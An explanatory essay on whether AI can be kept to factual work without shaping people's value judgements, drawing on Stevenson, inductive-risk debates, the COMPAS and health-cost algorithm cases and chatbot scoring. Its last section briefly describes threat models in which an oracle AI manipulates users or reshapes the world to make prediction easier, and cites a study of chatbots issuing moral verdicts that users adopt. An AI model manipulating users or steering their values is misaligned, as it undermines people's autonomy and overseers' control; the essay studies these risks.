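# Can AI be confined to factual work, or will it shape human value judgements?

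## What does it mean to confine AI to factual questions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, write software and answer questions on almost any subject, including politics. A common view is that machines will take over questions of fact, while people keep questions of value, which concern what is good, right, fair or worth more. The confinement claim is that people can maintain this division by limiting AI to factual and technical work, and so keep conflicts over values for themselves. A society that accepted this claim could hand over much expert work to AI without worrying that it was also handing over its politics.

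In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (October 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes fact-based decisions from judgement-based ones. If an AI were demonstrably better than a doctor at reading a test result and diagnosing cancer, he argues, anyone would choose the AI, because people want the more accurate tool. He expects other factual tasks to follow the same course as chess. Humans were the best players until the computer Deep Blue beat the best of them in the 1990s. For some time afterwards, a good player paired with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the computer wins. Schneier considers immigration policy a matter of judgement, with no single right answer, like a dispute between one person's right to play music and another's right to quiet. He concludes that the fundamental value judgements "will likely remain our domain",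 though people might set the rules and have machines apply them and send the hard cases back.

A year earlier, Matt Prewitt had proposed a similar line as a rule of conduct. *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (Prewitt, 2024) argues that people should keep AI away from their own value judgements. Someone deciding whom to marry, or what to do for a friend in distress, may reasonably use AI to explore the contours of the decision. But Prewitt considers it an abdication of responsibility to welcome AI's influence on the parts that no evidence can settle. He concedes that facts and values "bleed into each other", and that AIs which help with mundane tasks will inevitably influence people's deeper judgements, but he still thinks people should follow the rule as far as possible. If he is right about that influence, confining AI to factual questions would not stop it from shaping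 people's value judgements.

### Final say and influence

Statements of this kind can mean at least three different things, and the arguments for them have little in common.

A writer who wants to confine AI to factual questions may mean that AI cannot make value judgements well. Schneier comes close to this when he calls justice an inherently human quality, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that such questions have no right answer, since a machine can hardly be bad at finding an answer that does not exist. Prewitt rejects that premise. He thinks that human value judgements are fallible and that a machine could in principle make better ones, but he objects that nobody could ever establish that it had, because any way of scoring moral advice already assumes a moral position.

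Or the writer may mean that AI should not have the final say, however capable it becomes. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, held this view. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". He granted that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself, so his objection does not depend on machines' shortcomings.

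The confinement claim can, finally, be read as a forecast that AI will not affect how people judge. Schneier does not assert this and Prewitt denies it, but the claim is much less reassuring without it. Weizenbaum doubted it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, he argued that computers had amplified older pressures towards man's "ever more mechanistic image" of himself. On this account, computers were changing people's outlook well before anyone proposed to let the machines decide anything.

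The confinement claim has two versions. On the authority version, people and not AI make the final value judgement. On the influence version, AI does not change how people make that judgement. The first can be true while the second is false, as in chess. Tournament players choose every move without a computer's help, but Prewitt notes that today's top players are better than those of the past partly because they learn from chess engines. He does not object to this in chess, where winning and losing show whether the lessons were good. But values have no fixed rules, so a person whose moral judgement has changed under AI's influence has no sure way to tell whether it has improved or declined. For the same reason, he thinks keeping "humans in the loop" of important decisions is not enough if those humans have already handed crucial steps of their thinking to an AI.

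There is some evidence that this happens outside chess. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, describes groups of conversations in which the AI delivers confident moral verdicts on users' romantic partners and prescribes what to do about the relationship. The users appear to come back for further verdicts and to accept them without reasoning of their own, although nobody took the decision away from them. These groups illustrate severe cases, and the researchers inferred that users accepted the verdicts, so the study establishes a pattern but not how common it is. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a subtler effect, a temporary shift in people's value priorities toward a personal focus after they interact with language models. Both results count against the influence version but not the authority version.

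### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Confining AI to factual questions also requires a way to tell which parts of a dispute are factual. The philosopher Charles Stevenson offered one in a 1941 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), that distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to let the matter rest, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that both attitudes cannot be satisfied, and neither is content to let the other's attitude stand. Friends who want to eat at different restaurants disagree in this second way.

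Most moral arguments involve both disagreement about facts and disagreement in attitude. Stevenson's main example is a union that demands higher wages from a company. The two sides may dispute how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit, and inquiry can settle these questions. But the union is for the raise and the company is against it, and this opposition determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. Wages from fifty years ago are irrelevant because learning what they were would change nobody's attitude. The union will drop its claims about living costs, proven or not, once the company comes to favor the raise, but the dispute will continue if the two sides agree on every fact and still want different things.

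A value conflict is a disagreement that would remain even if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reproduces an example from Stevenson's 1944 book. John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

The immigration debate involves both factual questions and value judgements. Whether new arrivals lower the wages of workers already in the country, in which jobs and for how long, is a factual question, and so is whether immigrants commit more crimes than people born there. Data bear on both, and an AI might well come to answer them better than any human expert. Even if it did and everyone accepted its answers, people could still disagree about how much a loss to a low-paid citizen should count against a larger gain to a migrant,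 whether relatives of residents should come before skilled strangers, what a country owes to refugees, and whether a state has any right to keep peaceful people out. Someone who believes people have a right to move freely between countries may hold that view whatever the effect on wages.

How much disagreement would remain once the facts were settled is less certain than Schneier's example suggests. Stevenson observed that attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who comes to believe that a live coal will burn, for example, no longer wants to touch it. He thought it logically possible that two people could share every belief, make no error of reasoning and still want different things, because of temperament, upbringing or social position, but he declined to say whether this was likely in practice. The immigration debate may therefore contain a large value conflict, or a modest one that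 factual disputes have enlarged.

Some philosophers reject Stevenson's picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a rival view alongside his, that people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong hold incompatible beliefs that cannot both be true, just as with a disagreement over the age of the Earth. If that view is right, Schneier is mistaken that there is "no factual answer" to such questions, and the case for keeping them in human hands needs another basis, perhaps Prewitt's worry about checking the answers or Weizenbaum's about what machines ought to do. The immigration debate can be sorted the same way on either view, because a believer in moral truth can still ask what would remain in dispute once everyone agreed about wages and crime.

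Economists have a version of the same split that makes it easy to see where AI is supposed to fit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction, and they reserve the word "judgment" for the process of determining payoffs, that is, of working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Suppose a voter is considering a proposal to admit more foreign workers. She values the result at +4 if local wages hold up and at −6 if they fall, against 0 for leaving the law alone. With *p* as the probability that wages hold up, the proposal is worth

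4*p* − 6(1 − *p*).

If an AI puts *p* at 0.7, the voter's expected payoff is 2.8 − 1.8 = +1, and she supports the proposal. If a better forecast puts *p* at 0.5, her expected payoff is 2 − 3 = −1, and she opposes it, although she values each outcome as before. Her neighbour minds a fall in wages twice as much and scores it at −12. At *p* = 0.7, his expected payoff is 2.8 − 3.6 = −0.8, so he opposes the proposal on the same forecast that led her to support it. The voter changed her mind because her belief about *p* changed, but she and her neighbour disagree because they have different attitudes to a fall in wages.

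Under the confinement claim, the AI would supply *p* and the voters would supply the payoffs. Suppose the first voter spends an evening discussing immigration with a chatbot, and her −6 becomes −12. She still casts the vote, so the authority version holds, but the influence version fails, because her payoff changed without any change in the forecast. An influence version that ruled out any effect on people's verdicts would be false from the start, because a useful forecast will sometimes change a verdict. The more serious concern is that AI could change the payoffs themselves, or which outcomes a person thinks to assign a payoff to.

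### How developers make a chatbot

The systems that people consult about such questions are mostly chatbots, which developers build from a language model, a large neural network trained to predict text. The training program takes a passage from a vast collection of writing, has the network assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the actual continuation becomes a little more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. If it is given the opening of a speech for or against immigration, it will continue the speech on the same side.

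Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the network to imitate sample conversations that demonstrate the answers they want. Then raters, who may be people or other models following written instructions, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts the raters' preferences as scores. They then have the assistant produce answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly, but no such check exists for a good answer on immigration policy.

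Value judgements therefore enter a chatbot before any user asks it a question. A rater who compares two replies about asylum law judges their tone, balance and omissions as well as their accuracy. Some developers also write down their aims. IFIT's *Values in Conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Integrated Transitions, points to the constitution that reportedly plays a key role in how the AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude, and counts 92 uses of the word "values" in it. An assistant that answers only factual questions still reflects other people's preferences about answers, though this doesn't prove that its factual answers lean one way or another.

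### How factual work could reach values

An AI that did only factual work might still affect what people value in several ways, some of which arise from the work itself. An AI asked whether immigration lowers wages, for example, has to settle whose wages to count, over what period, and how strong the evidence must be before it reports an effect. Data alone do not determine these choices, and different choices can produce findings that help different sides of the debate.

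Predictions can also change what they predict. A widely believed forecast that a town will turn against newcomers may alter how its residents and politicians behave. Prewitt describes how something similar could happen to moral opinion. Developers can build systems that predict how people will answer questions of value, and people may start to defer to the predictions because thinking such questions through takes scarce time and attention. Suppose a system correctly predicts the answers of 70 people in 100, and 10 of the other 30 then adopt its answer. Its accuracy has risen to 80%, even though the system itself has not improved.

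An answer about immigration has room for only a handful of the thousands of true statements that bear on it. If facts count in a moral argument because they can change attitudes, as Stevenson held, then whoever picks the facts has some control over which attitudes change. Wording can also change attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson distinguished giving reasons, which works through beliefs, from what he called persuasion, which works through the emotional charge of words, metaphor and repetition. A summary of the evidence can influence readers in both ways.

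Users who ask AI for advice invite it to influence their value judgements. People who come to a chatbot for facts about a dispute at work or at home may go on to ask who is in the wrong. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations most often risked distorting users' value judgements through verdicts on somebody's character, and next most often through advice that directed users towards a course of action when it could have helped them clarify their own values. The paper draws the line between facts and values much where Stevenson would, treating a mistake about a person's height as an error about reality but a verdict on their moral character as a matter of values.

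The last route is through preferences that a system has learned. What people want is a question of fact. In Stevenson's example, two men disagree about whether most voters will favour a tax. They hold opposed beliefs about other people's attitudes, but their own attitudes to the tax need not differ. By his standard, an AI that estimates a person's political preferences is therefore doing factual work. AI Frontiers published *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, on the same day as Schneier's remarks on immigration. It imagines a digital proxy that knows a citizen's political preferences as well as the citizen does, or better, follows every issue on the ballot and casts votes in real time. The excerpt presents this as quickly becoming feasible, and as a gain for representation only if people do not let it erode their democratic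 instincts. The citizen could still overrule the proxy, but most votes would be based on a prediction of what the citizen would have said, without the citizen having considered the question.

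## Can factual and technical work be done without value judgements?

The claim that AI can be confined to factual work assumes that a person or a machine can finish the factual part of a question before anyone makes a value judgement. Philosophers were debating that assumption long before AI, mostly by asking whether scientists could work this way.

### The case for separation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that the moral writers he had read moved, without notice, from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and that writers who introduced it should explain how it could follow from those factual statements. On the usual reading, facts alone never imply a value judgement. Even an AI that knew every fact about immigration could not derive the right policy from them without a premise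 about what matters.

Hume's argument covers only the step from facts to values, and leaves open whether people can establish the facts without relying on values. In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber held that researchers should keep their empirical findings apart from their own value judgements. Research could show which means would achieve a goal, what the side effects would be and whether two goals conflicted, but people had to choose the goals themselves. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) defends a modern form of this view, on which scientists should not justify their findings by appeal to moral or political values. One reason it gives is that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a handful of experts. The other is that people lose some control over their own lives if the findings they rely on contain moral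 assumptions. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that answers millions of people.

This ideal applies to only part of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) lists three places where philosophers widely accept a role for values, which are the choice of problems to study, the ethical limits on methods such as experiments on people, and society's use of the results. They disagree about the work in between, when researchers gather evidence, interpret it and decide what it shows.

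### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter this work too. He set aside the familiar points that scientists are human and that somebody has to choose what to study, because a defender of separation can reply that neither is part of scientific method. His own argument has three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
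2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

If all three claims are true, scientists make value judgements as part of their job. Hardly anyone disputes that evidence falls short of proof. *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, the introduction to Douglas's (2009) book on science and policy, notes that hypothesis testing is inductive and so always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory. To support the claim about mistakes, Rudner argued that people would want very strong evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting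 a true one, where the two errors have different consequences.

A short calculation shows where the value judgement comes in. A health agency has to decide whether to warn anglers about fish from a river that may contain dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Let *p* be the probability that the fish are harmful. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, in which people give up good food for nothing, and *M* the cost of a miss, in which they eat contaminated fish. A correct decision costs nothing. A warning costs *F* if the fish are harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence costs *M* if the fish are harmful, so its expected cost is *pM*. The agency should therefore warn if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

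*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the evidence puts *p* at 8%, a parent who counts a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm will want a warning, because her threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A neighbour who depends on the fish for food and counts a miss as only 5 times worse will not want one, because that puts the threshold at 1/6, or about 16.7%. They agree about the evidence but disagree in attitude, in Stevenson's sense. An agency that simply announces that the fish are safe has adopted the neighbour's weighting of the two errors over the parent's.

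Values make little difference when the evidence is very strong. If a claim is 99.9% likely to be true, only someone who thinks a false alarm is at least 999 times worse than a miss has reason to withhold it. Douglas accepts that scientists need not weigh the consequences of error when they have virtually no chance of being wrong, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. Much of what people ask of AI is similar, such as checking a sum or finding the date of a treaty.

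Rudner placed the value judgement at the point where a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks much earlier, and her main example is a study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed the chemical to rats for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Experts re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts each time. In 1990 seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote.

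A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as healthy will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation. Treating every borderline slide as cancerous has the opposite effect. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would normally limit the problem, because errors would then be spread evenly across treated and untreated animals. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from those groups, which also had most of the borderline cases.

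The toxicologists also had to interpret the results. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a dose that gave cancer to one additional rat in a hundred. Scientists could therefore take the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose as evidence of a threshold below which dioxin is harmless, or attribute it to the study's small size. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

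### Could an adviser report only probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner by denying that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor who plans to inoculate children needs much more confidence in it than a vet who plans to inoculate pet monkeys, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will rely on it. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once for everybody will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each apply their own values. On the river, the agency would publish the 8% figure, and the parent and her neighbour would make different decisions about dinner. The confinement claim proposes the same division of labour for AI.

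Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 8%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He acknowledged that his position needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and that it bore little resemblance to scientific practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought these problems might be fatal to his view but would not rescue Rudner's.

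The dioxin study is a harder problem for Jeffrey because any probability the agency publishes depends on how the pathologists classified the borderline slides. If they classified them with a particular balance between false positives and false negatives in mind, the figure already reflects their values. The parent cannot remove that influence because she never learns about the slides.

Betz's defence partly answers this. He agrees that Rudner's argument would succeed if advisers had to give plain answers, such as "dioxin causes cancer". But they can also hedge by reporting a range, calculating the result under each plausible reading of the data, or making a finding conditional on an assumption. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and matches the form of a statement to each. These forms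 range from a full probability distribution, for processes scientists know well, to a report that they barely understand the process.

In the river case, the agency might find that *p* is 3% if it counts borderline slides as healthy and 15% if it counts them as cancerous. The neighbour's threshold is 16.7%, so he can eat the fish whichever pathologists are right. The parent's threshold of 4.8% falls inside the range, so her decision depends on an unresolved scientific question. This is less than she wanted to know, but nobody has used their own values to settle the question for her.

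Douglas further objects, in a passage Betz quotes, that an adviser who describes the uncertainty still has to decide that the description is accurate enough. In her view, "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that advisers can weaken a statement until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. Someone could in theory doubt those claims too, but no decision depends on that doubt.

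Betz is probably right that a sufficiently cautious statement avoids inductive risk, but caution makes statements less useful. "It is possible that the fish are harmful" is certainly true, but it is true of nearly all food. An adviser has to choose how much certainty to give up to tell people something they can use, and the right choice depends on what those people stand to lose from a mistake and from a vague answer. Betz accepts that the concern that policymakers may ignore overly nuanced advice needs further study, but says the philosophers who raise it give little detailed evidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but she reaches his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, holding that they must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

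Defenders of the ideal also worry about the consequences of abandoning it. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who lets moral and political values help justify hypotheses must also accept some of the practices behind science's replication problems, such as bias towards a study's funder. For example, a chemical company could defend reading every borderline slide as healthy by arguing that overregulation is costly.

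Douglas's 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, offers a partial answer. According to Melinda Fagan's review, Douglas allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence to demand, but not a direct one, in which a scientist accepts a claim because it would be welcome. This rules out wishful thinking, but it doesn't obviously rule out the company's argument, which is about the consequences of error. Fagan also doubts that Douglas has moved very far from the value-free ideal. She suggests that if better evidence leaves less for values to decide, Douglas's arguments would equally support keeping the role of values as small as possible.

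### When should a chatbot call something safe?

If the parent asked a chatbot about the fish, a chatbot that followed Jeffrey's advice would report 8% and leave the decision to her. That works for the risk she asked about but not for the rest of the answer. The fish might also contain mercury or parasites, the river might be closed to fishing, and the risks might be different for a child. If the chatbot gave a probability for every possible risk, nobody would read the answer. It has to leave most of them out, and each time it does, it treats a risk as too unlikely or too mild to mention. Even a chatbot with no tendency to pick facts that would sway her needs some threshold for which risks to include.

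Developers influence these thresholds when they decide how to score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise the score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits when it is unsure. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Giving a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know" treats an error as no worse than admitting uncertainty, though the tests' designers may never have thought of this as a value judgement.

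Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should announce a confidence target, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *q* of being right would then expect to score

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering, and this is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75% a mistake costs 3 points, and with a target of 90% it costs 9. The formula does not determine what the target should be. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm that a wrong answer would do, which is much greater for a question about drug doses than for one in a pub quiz.

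The user could choose the confidence target herself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that earlier methods of training models to admit ignorance built in one attitude to risk, regardless of what a particular user needed. The paper describes a method that teaches a model to follow a confidence target in the user's request, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. Jeffrey had mentioned this kind of solution as an alternative to reporting probabilities, in which the scientist would make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis. No scientist could do that for every reader, but a chatbot could because it answers one person at a time.

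A confidence target has limits, however. It controls whether the model answers. It treats a wrong "safe" as no worse than a wrong "dangerous", which neither the parent nor her neighbour would accept. Most users will never set a target, so they will get the developer's default. Some decisions also affect other people. The parent can choose a threshold for her own dinner, but a town deciding whether to close the river needs one for everybody.

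Tests of factual accuracy may not reveal which values a developer has chosen for a model. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training particular values into language models did not change their performance at answering questions, but substantially changed how often they refused unsafe requests. This also gives some support to the claim that AI can be confined to factual work, since it suggests that developers can alter a model's values without making it less accurate about facts.

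### Words that describe and judge at once

Inductive risk concerns how much evidence a claim needs, while a separate argument concerns the words used to state it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality "thick". Thick words describe and evaluate at the same time, whereas thin words such as "good" or "wrong" carry little information about what somebody did. Hilary Putnam's main example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), was "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, but a historian can also report that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation. If people can't state the facts of history without such words, they can't delegate that factual work to AI without also delegating some value judgements.

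The usual reply is that people can separate a thick word into a description and a value judgement. On this view, "cruel" means something like "causing suffering deliberately or with indifference", plus disapproval. A chatbot asked whether a political party is extremist could avoid the word and report that the party's leaders reject election results and have praised attacks on opponents. The user could then decide whether to condemn the party. People can also report how others use a thick word without endorsing the judgement, as when an atheist explains which acts a religion considers blasphemous.

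Putnam, drawing on John McDowell, thought that this separation fails. A surgeon who knowingly causes pain is not cruel, while a teacher who mocks a shy pupil may be, and no neutral definition seems to identify the right cases in advance. To apply the word to a new case, a person has to understand why people object to cruelty. This is a serious objection to replacing "cruel" with a formula. It matters less when a chatbot has to describe one event, because it can report what the teacher said and how the pupil reacted without a general definition. The description will be longer, and someone still has to choose which details to include.

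"Safe" is one of the easier words to separate into a factual claim and a value judgement. Calling the fish safe means claiming that the probability of harm is low and that a risk of that size is acceptable. The agency can state the probability and let the parent decide whether to accept the risk. "Extremist" is harder to separate, because people disagree about which facts the word covers as well as about what to think of them.

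### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts in parts of the United States use software to estimate the probability that a defendant will commit another crime, and the estimate may inform decisions about bail, parole or sentencing. This technical task might seem to avoid problems of wording and advice, because whether someone reoffends is a matter of fact and programmers can check the predictions against what happened.

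In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high risk did reoffend.

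Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct, and that in these circumstances one led to the other. Her argument uses four quantities. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates as low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates as high risk. If *b* is the base rate, then

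false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The table gives an invented example with a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 300 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
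| Reoffenders rated high risk | 210 | 210 |
| Reoffenders missed | 90 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 140 | 140 |
| All non-reoffenders | 300 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The program makes the same number of each kind of mistake in both groups. It rates 140 harmless people as high-risk in each, but Group A has only 300 harmless people and Group B has 700, so a harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk. If low-risk defendants served one year and high-risk defendants three, the harmless people in Group A would serve about six months longer on average than those in Group B.

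The developers could instead equalise the error rates. If the program missed 30% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, its precision would be 78% in Group A and 60% in Group B, so "high risk" would mean a different probability of reoffending in each group. Chouldechova reports that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, scores cannot meet three conditions at once: they are calibrated, so that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group; reoffenders have the same average score in each group; and non-reoffenders also have the same average score in each group.

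Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS had roughly equal precision for the two groups at most cut-offs for a high-risk rating, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off.

More data could not settle which measure the developers should equalise. Someone who thinks a rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it will care about equal precision, while someone who thinks harmless people should run the same risk of wrongly losing their liberty, whichever group they belong to, will care about equal false-positive rates. These two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree, so their disagreement is about values. They might agree to choose the program that does the least harm overall, but they would then have to decide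 how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not. Chouldechova cites estimates ranging from 2.6 to more than 15 times worse. By the rule for warnings, those ratios imply treating a defendant as high risk when the probability of reoffending is above about 28% or about 6%, respectively.

Better predictions would reduce the conflict. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the same base rates would give false-positive rates of 5% and about 2%. But predictions of how people will behave years from now may never be that accurate, and courts have to make decisions in the meantime.

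### Choosing what to predict

The developers of COMPAS at least knew what they wanted to predict, although records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. Developers often can't observe what they care about and have to measure something else instead. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known case in *Science* in 2019. American health systems were using an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care.

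The algorithm predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

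It was a factual mistake to assume that cost tracked need equally well in both groups, and the researchers could show this by comparing the scores with other records of the patients' health. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the parties could agree on all the data. But choosing what to predict also involved a value judgement. A hospital might have reason to look for expensive patients if it wants to save money, or for sick ones if it wants to relieve illness. Measuring how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would not have shown which of these aims it ought to serve.

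### Which choices can people take back?

Rudner makes a strong case that an adviser can't give plain answers to uncertain and consequential questions without relying on any value judgement. But it doesn't follow that the values have to be the adviser's own. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements in their work, and an adviser who has stated a judgement precisely can usually ask someone else to make it.

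It is easiest to leave value judgements to people who answer to the public when the choices are few and important. A town council can decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one poisoning. A legislature can decide whether risk scores should have equal precision or equal false-positive rates, and a hospital can decide whether it is looking for costly patients or sick ones. Each of these choices can be stated in a sentence that people without technical training can debate. Experts or an AI can then work out the consequences of each option without making the value judgement. The authority version of the confinement claim can hold for choices like these.

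Classifying slides is more difficult. An AI that summarises 500 studies will make thousands of small decisions about which results to trust and how to describe them, and no council could review them all. It may be enough to repeat the analysis under strict and lenient rules and report any conclusion that changes. Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to do this thoroughly. AI could make it much less work, since a program can read the same slides under ten different rules without ten panels of pathologists, but somebody would still have to decide which rules to vary.

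People also can't take back a choice that they don't know about. The hospitals that used the cost algorithm had not debated cost against need and chosen cost. The problem came to light because outside researchers obtained both the scores and the patients' health records. Many of the thresholds in a chatbot are equally hard to see from outside, and a user who receives a short, confident answer has little reason to ask about them. If nobody else sets them, they stay where the developer's scoring and training put them. In that case people have still made the value judgements, but those people are a company's employees, and the patients, defendants and voters who live with the results had no part in making them.

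## Would an AI that only predicts, and has no goals, leave human values alone?

Some researchers want to confine AI through its design, rather than rely on users' self-discipline or a company's choice of thresholds. One proposed system would answer questions but take no actions, another would know only science and engineering, and a third would make forecasts without pursuing any goal. These researchers mostly worry about losing control of a powerful machine, and say little about moral opinion. But a machine with no goals would have no reason to push anyone towards a particular view of immigration, so their designs are strong candidates for an AI that supplies facts and leaves values alone.

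### Oracles and tools

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the writer Gwern Branwen lists some of Bostrom's worries in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. It might also change the world to make it easier to predict. Public opinion, for example, would be easier to forecast if everybody held the same opinion.

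Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without a goal. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he describes an agent as a program that calculates which action would best achieve some result and then carries it out. A "tool AI" makes the same calculation but only shows people the answer. His example is Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argues that a tool AI has no reason to trick anyone because it isn't trying to maximise anything.

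Branwen doubts that people will be content with tools. Travellers want to arrive, so a car that drives itself is more useful to them than directions. Human approval also slows a system down. If the checks take up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. He adds that agents will learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool can suggest will tend to involve using the tool itself, because its owner has no more capable resource. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are already trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

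None of this shows that a pure tool is impossible, and a company could sell both agents and a forecasting tool. Branwen's remark about Google Maps matters more for human values. The program only lists routes, but many drivers follow them, which changes the traffic. A residential street it recommends can fill with cars even though the program has no goal for how busy that street should be.

### AI that knows nothing about people

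A stricter approach is to build a system that knows nothing about people. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this approach as "STEM AI" in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train the system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. A system with no model of human psychology should be much worse at deceiving people. It could still help design a battery or a vaccine, but it would be little use for running a company, counselling a patient or drafting a law.

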